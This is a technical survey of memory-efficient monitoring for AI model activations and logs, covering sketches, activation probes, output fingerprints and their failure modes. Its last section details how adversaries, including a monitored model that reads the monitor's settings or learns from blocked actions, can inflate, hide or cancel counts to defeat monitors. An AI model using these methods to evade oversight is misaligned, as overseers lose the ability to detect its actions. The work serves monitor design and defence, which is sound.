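*Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching* (Sharan, Gopalan and Wieder, 2018) shows how to use a sketch in two tests for unusual data. Both tests start from the k strongest directions, which span the main subspace.

The projection distance measures how far a vector lies outside this subspace. In the example with two activations, the main subspace is the diagonal. The vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to it, so its squared distance is 2. The squared distance of (2, 1) is 0.5.

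The leverage score measures how unusual a vector is within the subspace. The program squares the vector's dot product with each main direction, divides by the energy in that direction and adds up the results. This is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that gives less weight to deviations in directions where the data varies a lot. The vector (20, 20) lies on the diagonal, so its projection distance is zero, but its leverage score is 800/8 = 100, compared with about 0.6 for (2, 1).

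Sharan and colleagues prove that a sketch of the covariance matrix can approximate both scores for every vector, provided that the main directions are clearly stronger than the rest. They also analyse a smaller sketch, which keeps the covariance matrix of randomly projected vectors. If each projected vector has 200 numbers, this matrix takes only 160 kilobytes. However, its guarantee covers only the total error over all vectors, so the score of any particular vector may be badly wrong. The larger sketch is therefore better for a monitor looking for one unusual conversation, and it still takes only a few megabytes.

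The program needs two passes over the data because it has to find the main directions before it can score anything. A monitor can instead build its sketch from yesterday's activations and use it to score today's.

In their experiments, Sharan and colleagues used three datasets with between 5,409 and 100,000 numbers per record. They computed the exact scores, labelled the records with the highest scores as anomalies, and checked whether the sketches picked out the same records. They used random projections in place of Frequent Directions because the available software could not handle data consisting mostly of zeros. With a sketch about ten times as large as k, the F1 score was above 0.75 in most settings. (The F1 score combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

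The results were best for a dataset in which ten directions explained 87% of the variation, and worst for RCV1, a collection of news stories in which 200 directions explained only 25%. The method would work well on activations only if a few directions explained most of their variation. The experiments also tested only whether a sketch reproduces the exact scores, not whether those scores identify dangerous requests. An unusual activation may come from a rare language or an odd file format, and a dangerous request may produce ordinary activations.

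*Streaming Anomaly Detection Using Randomized Matrix Sketching*, by Huang and Kasiviswanathan, describes a method that needs only one pass over the data. According to the abstract, reproduced on the blog Nuit Blanche (2014), the method maintains an approximate set of main directions and flags new data that these directions reconstruct poorly. Sharan and colleagues note that it uses Frequent Directions to approximate the projection distance.

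*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) describes an earlier monitoring method that applies sketching to gradients instead of activations. It is designed to detect inputs unlike a network's training data. Before deployment, the method uses a sketch to find the weight changes that most affect the network's predictions on the training data. For each new input, it measures how strongly other weight changes could affect the prediction. A strong effect suggests that the training data did not prepare the network for this input.

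Sharma and colleagues report that their method detected such inputs as well as existing methods or better, with less computation. But each direction it stores has as many numbers as the network has weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one direction takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The method also needs a gradient calculation for every input. Monitoring activations takes much less computation because the model computes them anyway.

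### Counting features and pairs of features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features, such as French text or a software vulnerability, drawn from a large dictionary. An operator can then count how often each feature is active and look for changes from one day to the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that the dictionary contains 100,000 features and 50 are active for each token. One eight-byte counter per feature takes 0.8 MB per layer, or 64 MB for all 80 layers, so a sketch is unnecessary. Running the autoencoder takes far more resources than storing the counts. Finding the active features takes about 819 million multiplications per token at each layer, which adds about 1% to the model's total computation if done for one layer and nearly doubles it if done for all 80.

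Pairs of features may reveal more than single features. A feature for chemistry and one for evading inspection may each be common, while their combination is rare and suspicious. But the features in the dictionary form about 5 billion possible pairs, and exact counters for all of them take 40 gigabytes per layer. That is still feasible for one table of running totals, but not for a separate table every hour.

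A Count-Min sketch can be too inaccurate for counting how often two features are active together. Each token has 1,225 pairs of active features, so a billion tokens produce 1.2 trillion updates. With an ε of 10⁻⁷ and five rows, the sketch takes 1.1 gigabytes, and its estimates may be 122,500 too high. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 10,000 would occur together about ten times in a billion tokens. Even if they actually occurred together 10,000 times, the error could hide the difference.

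A Count Sketch of the same size would probably do better. If the updates were spread evenly over all pairs, the typical error in one row would be about 3,300, small enough for a count of 10,000 to stand out. Real features are not spread evenly, so an operator would have to measure the error on actual data.

A random sample is a strong alternative to the sketch here. If the program keeps the list of active features for one token in 100, it needs 2 gigabytes for a billion tokens. A pair of features that occurred together 10,000 times appears about 100 times in the sample, so the estimate has a standard error of about 10%. The operator can also use the lists later to answer questions about three or more features. The sketch is better when the operator needs many small summaries and cares only about common pairs.

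If the operator already knows which features matter, neither is necessary, because exact counts for every pair that includes at least one of 100 chosen features take only about 80 MB.

### A test on small neural networks

*Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (Antil and Verma, 2025) is the closest published test of sketches on a network's activations. Antil and Verma monitored networks during training. A record of gradients helps researchers diagnose when they have become so small that a network stops learning or so large that training becomes unstable.

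A layer's gradient is the product of two matrices. One contains the activations that enter the layer for a batch of training examples, and the other contains error signals that the program passes backwards through the network. Antil and Verma sketch only the activations. For every layer, their program keeps three matrices:

- X summarises the activations entering the layer.
- Y summarises the activations leaving it.
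- Z also summarises the activations leaving it, but with a different random matrix and additional random weights.

Each sketch is the product of a batch's activations and a random matrix. The program combines the results from successive batches in a moving average, which gives the old value a weight of 0.9 and the new batch 0.1. The sketches therefore stay the same size however long training lasts.

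For the main monitoring test, Antil and Verma trained two sixteen-layer networks, with 1,024 numbers per layer, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They set up the first to learn normally and the second to fail, though the paper gives two different accounts of how they caused the failure. The first reached over 95% accuracy within ten epochs, or passes through the training data, while the second stayed at 10 to 11%, no better than guessing.

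The sketches of the two networks were clearly different. The size of Z, which Antil and Verma use to estimate the gradient's size, ranged from 100 to 10,000 in the healthy network and stayed near 100 in the faulty one. The stable rank of Y, a measure of how many directions the data occupies, was 9.0 in the healthy network and 2.9 in the faulty one.

All the sketches together took 1.7 MB. Storing the complete gradient matrices once per epoch for five epochs would take 335 MB, so the sketches reduced memory by more than 99%. (The paper also gives this figure as 320 MB, which is the same amount in binary units.)

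The comparison overstates the sketches' advantage, because a monitor can track the size of gradients without keeping complete gradients. Ordinary training already computes every gradient exactly, so the program could calculate each one's size then and store one four-byte number per layer per epoch, or 320 bytes for sixteen layers and five epochs. The sketches save memory only if someone needs more than these sizes, and the test did not include such a case.

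There are also doubts about what the sketches measure. Z contains no error signals, so it cannot detect a gradient that vanishes while the activations look normal. Y has only nine columns, so its stable rank cannot exceed 9 and cannot distinguish a network that uses nine directions from one that uses 900. The accuracy figures were already enough to identify the faulty network without the sketches.

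Antil and Verma also tried to save memory in training itself by discarding the activations and reconstructing them from the sketches. In theory, this should reduce the memory for activations by 23 to 88%, but they found only modest gains, which the overhead of the sketches offset. A four-layer network on MNIST reached 93 to 95% accuracy with sketches and 98% without them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy was 80% with or without sketches, but they had sketched only some of the layers. In a third experiment on a physics equation, they trained the network normally and used the sketches only for monitoring, which added 0.57 MB of memory and did not affect the result.

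The experiments show that such sketches are easy to maintain during training and can reveal a severe failure. Even in a larger model with 80 layers of width 8,192, the same three matrices would take only 71 MB of memory. But the networks tested had at most about 17 million weights and a simpler structure than language models. Antil and Verma leave transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to future work.

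Schioppa reports that two patterns in the gradients of smaller networks did not hold for large language models. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning a language model for classification requires changes in only a small number of dimensions, but Schioppa found that a text-generation task required nearly as many dimensions as the full model has. These results concern gradients and weights, but they are a reason to measure how many directions a language model's activations occupy before choosing a sketch size.

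The moving average also makes it harder to monitor a deployed model. A batch has a weight of 0.1 when it arrives and less than 0.001 after another 44 batches. This smooths out noise in training but would erase a single dangerous conversation almost immediately.

### Probes that store only a score

Companies that monitor activations use probes that run alongside the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic examples to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real-world datasets, the probes scored a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation higher than an ordinary one more than 91% of the time on average. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, with a small fraction of the compute.

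Anthropic uses a linear probe as the first stage of a defence against requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The system takes 40 times less computation than checking every conversation with a language model. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

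Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their probes cost over 10,000 times less than a language model used for the same purpose. Their weighted error rate counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By this measure, the probe they selected had an error of 2.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.0%. Using Flash only for the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

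In their tests on long prompts, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts made up mostly of harmless code. The probe they selected instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, and it missed only 3%. Averaging a linear probe's scores gives the same result as applying the probe to the average activation, so any summary that stores only the average activation for each conversation would have the same weakness. An operator who wants to apply probes later must keep separate summaries for short passages.

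Kramár and colleagues also ran into a storage problem. When they trained a probe on long prompts, the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as with short prompts. Projecting or rounding the activations might have helped. Instead, they designed probes that worked on long prompts after training only on short ones, and these were almost as accurate as probes trained on long prompts.

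Probes still miss many attacks. When a language model disguised harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

The table shows how much space one layer of the 80-layer model would require for a billion tokens. The feature rows use the illustrative dictionary from above.

| What the operator keeps | Storage | What it can show later |
|---|---|---|
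| Full activations | 16.4 TB | Any property, using any probe |
| Projection to 1,024 numbers | 2 TB | Strong signals for a new linear probe |
| All 8,192 numbers, rounded to two bits | 2 TB | Weaker signals as well |
| One probe score per token | 2 GB | One property chosen in advance |
| Exact covariance matrix | 268 MB | Overall shape, but no individual tokens |
| Frequent Directions with 200 rows | 6.6 MB | The main directions only |
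| Counts of 100,000 features | 0.8 MB | How often each feature was active |
| Exact counts of all feature pairs | 40 GB | Which features occurred together |

A projected activation takes up as much space as the exact scores of 1,024 probes. Projected activations are therefore useful only for unforeseen questions when the activations can't be recomputed from text. Frequent Directions is easier to justify, because an operator can run it alongside the probes using a few megabytes an hour. It might reveal a shift in the model's activations that none of the probes measures, though someone would still need the text to find the cause.

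## Checking logged outputs with activation fingerprints

The summaries in the previous section describe what activations contained. A much smaller summary is enough to check whether a particular model computed a logged response from a particular prompt. The company running the model stores a fingerprint, a few bytes derived from the activations, with each record. To check the record later, a verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the logged prompt and response and compares the new activations with the fingerprint. Researchers have tested this use of fingerprints on large language models.

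Most of their work concerns customers who pay a provider to run an open model. To save money, the provider might secretly store the model's weights with fewer bits (quantization) or use a smaller model. It might also add instructions to the prompt. Honest mistakes can change a model's responses too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. An investigator reading old logs also needs to know which model and prompt produced a response.

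### Why an ordinary hash fails

A cryptographic hash is a suitable fingerprint only if all machines compute exactly the same activations, because changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated hash value. Machines often compute different activations because they round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result.

The bf16 format, which is common for activations, keeps only eight significant binary digits. If a program starts with 256 and adds 1 twice, it gets 256, because 257 rounds down each time. If it adds the two 1s first and then 256, it gets 258.

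Accelerators split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the chip type, the software version, the number of chips sharing the work and the number of requests they process together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports differences of 1 to 5% in a model's activations between two versions of NVIDIA's software. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model gave 80 different responses to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it always chose the most likely token.

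### How TOPLOC works

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses only the largest values of an activation, because rounding affects these least. Small values often result from two large numbers nearly cancelling, so a tiny rounding difference can change them completely. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its power of two, agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but only 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

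The provider's program creates the fingerprint in three steps, and the verifier checks it in two:

1. For every 32 tokens of the response, the program finds the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, ignoring their signs, and notes their positions. It does this once for the prompt as well.
2. It divides each position by a number m and keeps the remainder. It chooses m so that no two positions have the same remainder.
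3. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the remainders as x and the values as y, and stores its 128 coefficients together with m. The program uses whole-number arithmetic to avoid further rounding.
4. The verifier runs the trusted model on the prompt and response and finds the 128 largest values.
5. The verifier evaluates the stored polynomial at the new positions and compares the results with the new values.

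Suppose a fingerprint contains only two values, 9 at position 2 and 15 at position 5. The line y = 2x + 5 passes through both points, so the program stores only the numbers 2 and 5. A verifier with a different chip finds 9 and 14 at the same positions, which is close enough to the line's values of 9 and 15. A different model might have its largest values, 12 and 14, at positions 1 and 8, where the line gives 7 and 21, so the check fails.

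The comparison in step 5 allows for some rounding. The verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas (the remaining digits of each number), which range from 0 to 127 in bf16. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, if the mean difference between mantissas is above 10, or if the median difference is above 8.

TOPLOC gives similar activations different fingerprints, although the paper's subtitle calls it a form of locality-sensitive hashing. Changing one value generally changes all the polynomial's coefficients, so the verifier can detect the similarity only by evaluating the polynomial.

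The reported storage figures are correct. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, or 262 KB for 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues reduce this to 258 bytes, a factor of about 1,000. The coefficients take 256 of those bytes, and m presumably takes the other two. Most of the reduction comes from keeping only 128 of the 131,072 values. Ong and colleagues credit the polynomial, but storing the positions and values directly would take 768 bytes, so the polynomial saves only a factor of three.

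The fingerprints take up about 8 bytes per token, twice as much space as the text. A trillion tokens need about 8 terabytes of fingerprints, even for a model with much longer activations.

### What the 100% accuracy covers

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC made no errors in their tests. They used prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. They added Llama 3.1 70B for the tests in which they swapped models. To test whether honest providers would pass, they created fingerprints on one kind of hardware and checked them on another, using NVIDIA A100 chips and one or two RTX 4090s. They also combined three implementations of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another.

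| Situation | Differing exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest provider, different hardware or attention software | At most 28 |
| Provider added "Always praise tacos" to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Provider added an instruction to avoid discussing poverty | At least 74 |
| Provider added an instruction to advertise vitamins | At least 95 |
| Provider used a different model | At least 125 |

In another test, responses that a provider computed with 16-bit numbers always failed the check when the verifier used 32-bit numbers, because the mantissas differed.

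Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing errors from the hardware, attention and precision tests, then counted those same tests as successes, so the absence of false alarms is not an independent result. But the gap in the table is wide enough that any limit from 28 to 66 would have separated the honest runs from the altered ones. The tests were also small compared with a real log. They covered 1,200 responses for each hardware combination, and zero failures in 1,200 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.25%.

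The bigger limitation is that most of these changes were drastic. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and that eight-bit numbers differ only slightly from bf16 by their measure. Karvonen and colleagues say a single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization.

### Random projections instead of the largest values

Karvonen and colleagues propose a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The provider shortens the activation with a random projection, for example to 8 numbers, and stores the result. The verifier applies the same projection to the recomputed activation and measures the distance between the two short vectors.

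They compared how well this method and TOPLOC detect a subtle change: storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens with eight bits instead of sixteen. They measured accuracy only at thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to reach 0.999 on batches of 32 tokens.

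| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of chip | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of chip | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 and verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Activation-DiFR needs at most half as much storage, but the hardware matters more than the method, since using different chips increases the storage Activation-DiFR needs by a factor of 26. If the chips match, TOPLOC also does well here with less than its usual 8 bytes per token, so its fixed threshold seems to be a larger weakness than its fingerprint.

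Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, which is fairer than using the same runs for both. However, they trained a separate detector for each change, so the results apply to changes that a verifier has anticipated. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they left one widely used software library out of the honest group because the harmless differences it introduced were about as large as those from eight-bit storage. A verifier therefore has to decide which differences to tolerate before measuring any error rate.

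Activation-DiFR needs fewer tokens to detect larger changes. On the same model, it detected four-bit weights with a score of 0.985 from two tokens and 1.0 from four. But it scored only 0.51 when the provider used the wrong random seed or a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The activations depend on the tokens in the text, not on how the provider chose them.

A companion method, Token-DiFR, needs no fingerprint to check how each token was chosen. If the log contains the random seed, the verifier can repeat each choice, and more than 98% of the tokens should match. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR detected a wrong seed within 300 tokens and four-bit weights within 1,000, but it needed 10,000 to detect the eight-bit storage reliably. It missed a small change in temperature when the honest group included several types of hardware. An operator who already keeps the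 text can therefore check large batches by also storing the seeds, and needs activation fingerprints mainly to check single responses.

### Methods that do not rely on the last layer or on tolerances

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) covers all layers of the model. The provider first sends a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one exact set of activations. The verifier then picks some layers, asks for numbers from them, and checks that they match its own recomputation from the model's weights within a tolerance. The check takes 12 milliseconds and doesn't need a graphics chip. The commitment takes up 2 bytes per token, not counting the data exchanged during a check.

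In tests by Baser and colleagues, this method detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. The attacks included changes designed to leave the last layer nearly intact, such as adding noise in early layers or swapping single words in the prompt. The comparison needs independent confirmation because the results table gives a detection rate of 0% for storing complete last-layer activations, while the text describes that approach as a high-accuracy upper bound. Baser and colleagues' method is also hard to use on old logs. The provider can answer a check only with the exact activations it committed to, so it must either keep them or recompute them bit for bit.

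Cankaya shows that exact recomputation is often possible. The log has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the provider divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. An ordinary cryptographic hash of one late activation can then serve as the fingerprint. A 32-byte hash for a 600-token response takes about 0.05 bytes per token, plus the recorded settings. The hashes must match exactly, so the check detects any change that affects the numbers.

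The verifier does not need the same chip. Cankaya's program, which simulates NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, reproduced all 71 million values in a test of one part of a small model. But the experiments covered only NVIDIA chips, and the simulator does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use. Some software also adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so its results cannot be repeated exactly even on the same chip.

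*SVIP*, an earlier method, trains an additional network to recognise a model from its activations. *SVIP* reports missing fewer than 5% of substitutions and raising false alarms in fewer than 3% of honest cases. According to Ong and colleagues, it needs 20 KB per token.

### What a match confirms

A matching fingerprint confirms how a model computed a response, but not whether the response was harmful. The fingerprint still matches when the claimed model writes instructions for a weapon, and the check may fail when a slightly compressed model gives a harmless answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers a related kind of proof, similarly distinguishes a model's identity from its quality.

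Fingerprints therefore can't replace probes or classifiers. But an investigator who reruns a model on stored text could use them to check that the recomputed activations closely match the originals before applying a new probe.

The check requires the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the operator. If the operator deletes the text after thirty days, nobody can check the record. But as with a Count-Min sketch, anyone with the fingerprint and the model can still test guesses about the deleted text.

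It also requires a trusted copy of the model, but copies of the same model can differ. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that quantizing the same model on two types of processor produced different files for three of four formats. An exact check therefore needs the file that the provider used. Customers of a closed model have no copy, so *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider prove how far its answers to randomly chosen requests deviate from those of the claimed model.

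A match also does not show that the model wrote the response, because anyone can write a text, run the right model on it and obtain a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from this, because producing the fingerprint requires the computation that the provider wanted to avoid. However, they note that processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so a provider could still save money by writing responses with a cheaper model. Ong and colleagues concede that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

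The argument that tampering takes a lot of compute is even weaker for an employee who edits one logged response to hide an incident, since running the model once takes very little. The operator could prevent this by sending each fingerprint to an outside party as soon as the model responds.

A failed check doesn't prove cheating. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Three companies' outputs deviated noticeably from the reference, but two of those companies used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

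Verifiers can save computation by checking a random sample of records. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same number of checks would almost certainly miss a single altered record in a large log.

All these error rates are also less reliable when someone prepares for the check. A provider who knows that the verifier looks only at the last layer can search for savings that barely affect that layer. Ong and colleagues think a much smaller model is unlikely to imitate a large one this well, but tests by Baser and colleagues suggest that less drastic changes can pass. Users could also make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors.

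## How chosen inputs break the guarantees

Fingerprint checks and most sketches become less reliable when someone chooses inputs to defeat them, because their guarantees assume that the input does not depend on their random choices. The harm an adversary can do depends on what they can see and on the direction of the error. An overestimate raises a false alarm, while an underestimate may hide the adversary's campaign.

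### What an adversary can see

*Compact Frequency Estimators in Adversarial Environments* (Markelon, Filić and Shrimpton, 2023) distinguishes four settings, based on whether the hash functions and the sketch's stored counters are each public or secret. In all four, the adversary can send items and ask for estimates.

Operators rarely show anyone a monitor's estimates, but they may block an account when an estimate crosses a threshold. The blocked user learns only that the estimate was high enough. The table shows what three possible adversaries could probably see.

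| | Hash functions | Stored counters | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Hidden, unless the software uses fixed ones | Hidden | Only through effects, such as a block |
| Insider with access to the monitor | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Monitored model | Hidden, unless it can read the monitor's code and settings | Hidden, with the same exception | Only through effects, such as a refused tool call |

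The exception for fixed hash functions matters in practice. Markelon and colleagues found that RedisBloom, an add-on to the Redis database, used fixed, public hash functions in its frequency sketches, and they contacted Redis about it. An adversary who knows the hash functions can search for inputs that break the guarantees on their own computer. If the functions are secret, the adversary has to send traffic to learn about them, which the operator can notice and slow down. An insider can avoid sending this traffic by testing inputs on a copy of the sketch.

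The monitored model supplies part of the stream, because its responses and tool calls enter the log. A model that works on the company's own code might be able to read the monitor's settings, and would then know as much as an insider. Otherwise, it can learn about the monitor only from the monitor's effects, and it has to carry that knowledge from one session to the next, for example in a file. This account of what the model could learn is a judgement about how AI companies work. The attacks below come from papers on data structures, none of which tests an AI log.

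### A sample that contains only the smallest items

The simplest attack is the one on random sampling mentioned earlier. Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1 and the adversary starts with 0.5. If the program skips it, the adversary sends 0.25, and if the program skips that too, 0.125. If the program samples 0.125, the adversary next sends 0.1875, halfway between 0.125 and 0.25. Each new number is larger than everything sampled so far and smaller than everything skipped. If the program samples one in 1,000 of a billion numbers, it ends up with the million smallest. An operator who estimates the stream's median from this sample gets a number smaller than 99.95% of the stream.

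The attack needs numbers with very many digits, because every step narrows the remaining range. The adversary can slow this down by sending numbers near the top of the range instead of the midpoint. The program skips most of them, and each skipped number removes only a thin slice of the range. But each of the million sampled numbers cuts the range to a thousandth, which uses up about ten binary digits, so the adversary would need numbers of more than eleven million binary digits, or 1.4 megabytes each. Operators usually take medians of simpler quantities, such as prompt length. If prompts can be up to a million tokens long, an adversary who sends midpoints runs out of new values after twenty steps.

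A sample still gives a good estimate of any share that the operator chose in advance, such as the share of conversations about medical advice. Woodruff and Zhou prove that a random sample of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² items misses such a share by ε or more with probability at most δ, even if the adversary sees every sampling decision. For an error below one percentage point with 99% probability, 106,000 records are enough. The attack on sampling is therefore a smaller worry for AI logs than the attacks on counting sketches.

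### Pushing the AMS estimate up or down

The AMS estimator adds a random sign for each arriving item to a running sum Z and uses Z² to estimate F₂, the sum of the squared counts. Suppose the adversary can add an item, look at the estimate and then remove it. If Z is positive, an item with a plus sign raises Z², and an item with a minus sign lowers it. The adversary keeps only the items that raise the estimate. After trying n items, the adversary has kept about n/2, nearly all with the same sign. The estimate is then about n²/4, while F₂ is only about n/2.

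Real AMS sketches average many sums. An item's signs agree with some of the sums and disagree with others, so each item the adversary keeps adds less to the estimate. In Woodruff and Zhou's version, the adversary keeps the ith item only if it raises the estimate by an amount of order √i, which a fixed fraction of items do. These increases add up to an estimate of at least order n^1.5, while F₂ is at most n. For a million items, the estimate is too high by a factor on the order of 1,000.

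A chatbot user usually can't take back a prompt, but an insider can run this test on a copy of the sketch. Another attack, devised by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, pushes the estimate down in streams where counts only rise.

The adversary first sends one item many times, so that the sums are large. They then send new items one at a time and watch the estimate. The first copy of an item changes the estimate by 1 + 2g, where g measures how well the item's signs agree with the current sums. Positive and negative values of g are equally likely. Two copies change the estimate by 4 + 4g in total. The adversary sends a second copy only when g is negative, so the average change per item is

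½(1 + 2|g|) + ½(4 − 4|g|) = 2.5 − |g|,

where |g| stands for its average size. If the first item was frequent enough, |g| is well above 2.5. The estimate then falls with each new item, on average, while the true F₂ keeps rising. With probability at least 90%, the estimate drops below half the true value at some point.

The number of records an attacker needs is proportional to the number of sums in the sketch. Adding sums makes the estimate more accurate on ordinary data, but it lengthens the attack without preventing it.

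### Inflating a count in Count-Min

Count-Min uses the smallest of several counters as its estimate, so the adversary has to raise all of the target's counters. A single item that shares all of them would be enough, but in a full-size sketch with five rows of 2,718,282 counters, only about one item in 10³² does.

It is much easier to find several items that together share all the target's counters. Markelon and colleagues call such a group a cover. In the miniature sketch from earlier, prompt J had counters of 28, 17 and 9. Prompt B shares the first, C the second and G the third. If someone sends B, C and G another 100 times each, the counters rise to 128, 117 and 109. The estimate for J is then 109, although J has occurred only twice.

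Suppose that the adversary knows the hash functions and tries random items against a sketch with d rows of w counters. While j rows are still uncovered, a new item covers one of them with a probability of about j/w, so the adversary needs about w/j tries to cover the next row. Adding these up from j = d to j = 1 gives an expected search of about

w · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d).

For five rows of 1,000 counters, the formula gives 2,283 items. In 10,000 trials, Markelon and colleagues needed 2,281 on average.

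For the full-size sketch, the search tests about 6.2 million items, which takes 31 million hash computations, little work for a laptop. The adversary then sends the five items in the cover repeatedly, and each round raises the target's estimate by 1. In a log of a billion records, the guarantee allows an overcount of up to 1,000, so a little over 5,000 of these records are enough to break it.

Choosing a smaller failure probability δ barely helps. The operator who wanted all of a million estimates to be right needed a δ of 10⁻⁸ and 19 rows instead of 5. The extra rows lengthen the adversary's search by only 55%, because the search length is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, which grows slowly with the number of rows d. The adversary then needs 19 records instead of 5 to add each unit of error. Widening the rows lengthens the search and increases memory use, both in proportion to the width.

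If the hash functions and counters are secret, the adversary can still find a cover by watching the target's estimate. They send new items one at a time to an empty sketch. The estimate stays at zero until the items sent so far cover every row, so the item that raises it must belong to a cover. To find the next member, they resend this item until the estimate stops rising, then go through the earlier items again until it rises again. This takes at most d rounds, and so up to d times as many insertions as when the hash functions are known. On a live system, other people's traffic would also change the estimate, and a user who sees only blocks would learn far less from each record.

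### False alarms and missed items

In an insertion-only stream, none of these attacks can make Count-Min undercount, because every arrival of an item raises all of its counters, whatever else the adversary sends. An attack can therefore cause false alarms, but it can't hide a prompt whose true count is above a fixed threshold. False alarms are still harmful if they lead the operator to block innocent users, or if reviewers get so many that they raise the threshold.

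This protection disappears when the operator subtracts yesterday's sketch from today's to find prompts that have become more common. Suppose the sketch has five rows and a prompt is about to rise by 10,000 occurrences. The adversary can choose three items that each share a counter with the prompt in a different row, and send each item 10,000 times the day before. In those three rows, the drop in the chosen items cancels the rise in the prompt. The median of the five estimates is then close to zero, and the monitor detects no change.

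HeavyKeeper, another method for finding frequent items, errs in the opposite direction. Each counter stores a count and a fingerprint (a short hash) of one item. The count rises when that item arrives. When a different item arrives, the program subtracts 1 with probability 0.9ᶜ, where c is the current count and 0.9 is the default base in Redis. If the count reaches zero, the new item replaces the old one. An item with a high count is therefore almost impossible to displace, which normally protects the frequent items that the operator wants to find.

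An adversary can use this rule to hide an item that will become frequent. Before the target first appears, they find a cover for it and send each item in the cover a few hundred times (about 269 in the experiments by Markelon and colleagues). Each arrival of the target then has only about a 5 × 10⁻¹³ chance of lowering one of these counts. The target never gains a counter, so its estimate stays at zero however often it occurs. With four rows, sending 1,076 records in advance can hide a million occurrences of the target.

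The attack is harder if the target is already frequent at the start, because the target then occupies its counters and is difficult to displace. The attack therefore suits someone who plans a campaign in advance.

The table shows the average error that Markelon and colleagues found in their tests of both sketches. Each attack could insert up to 1,048,576 items. The Count-Min estimates were too high by the amount shown, and the HeavyKeeper ones were too low.

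| Sketch | Rows and counters per row | Error with known hash functions | Error with everything hidden except estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-Min | 4 × 2,048 | 263,018 | 261,116 |
| Count-Min | 8 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 127,030 |
| HeavyKeeper | 4 × 1,024 | 1,047,503 | 1,038,805 |
| HeavyKeeper | 8 × 2,048 | 1,046,435 | 1,007,439 |

Keeping the hash functions and counters secret reduced the error by less than 4% in every case. But the adversary could ask for an estimate after every insertion, which a user of an AI service normally can't do, and these sketches were small. Finding a cover for the full-size sketch from estimates alone could take 31 million insertions, a noticeable share of a log with a billion records a day.

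### Flooding the stream

Some attacks succeed without breaking any guarantee. Most error bounds for counting grow with the length of the stream, so an adversary can raise the error the bound allows by sending many irrelevant records. The adversary doesn't need to know the hash functions, and the attack also works on deterministic methods.

To erase a prompt's count in Misra-Gries, an adversary has to flood the program with other records. With k counters, each round of subtraction lowers every count by 1 and uses up k + 1 records. If a prompt has occurred 50,000 times and the program has a million counters, erasing its count takes about 50 billion other records, or fifty days of traffic at a billion a day. With only 1,000 counters, it takes 50 million. An operator can therefore choose enough counters to make flooding impractical, and the bound will hold even if the adversary knows everything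 about the program.

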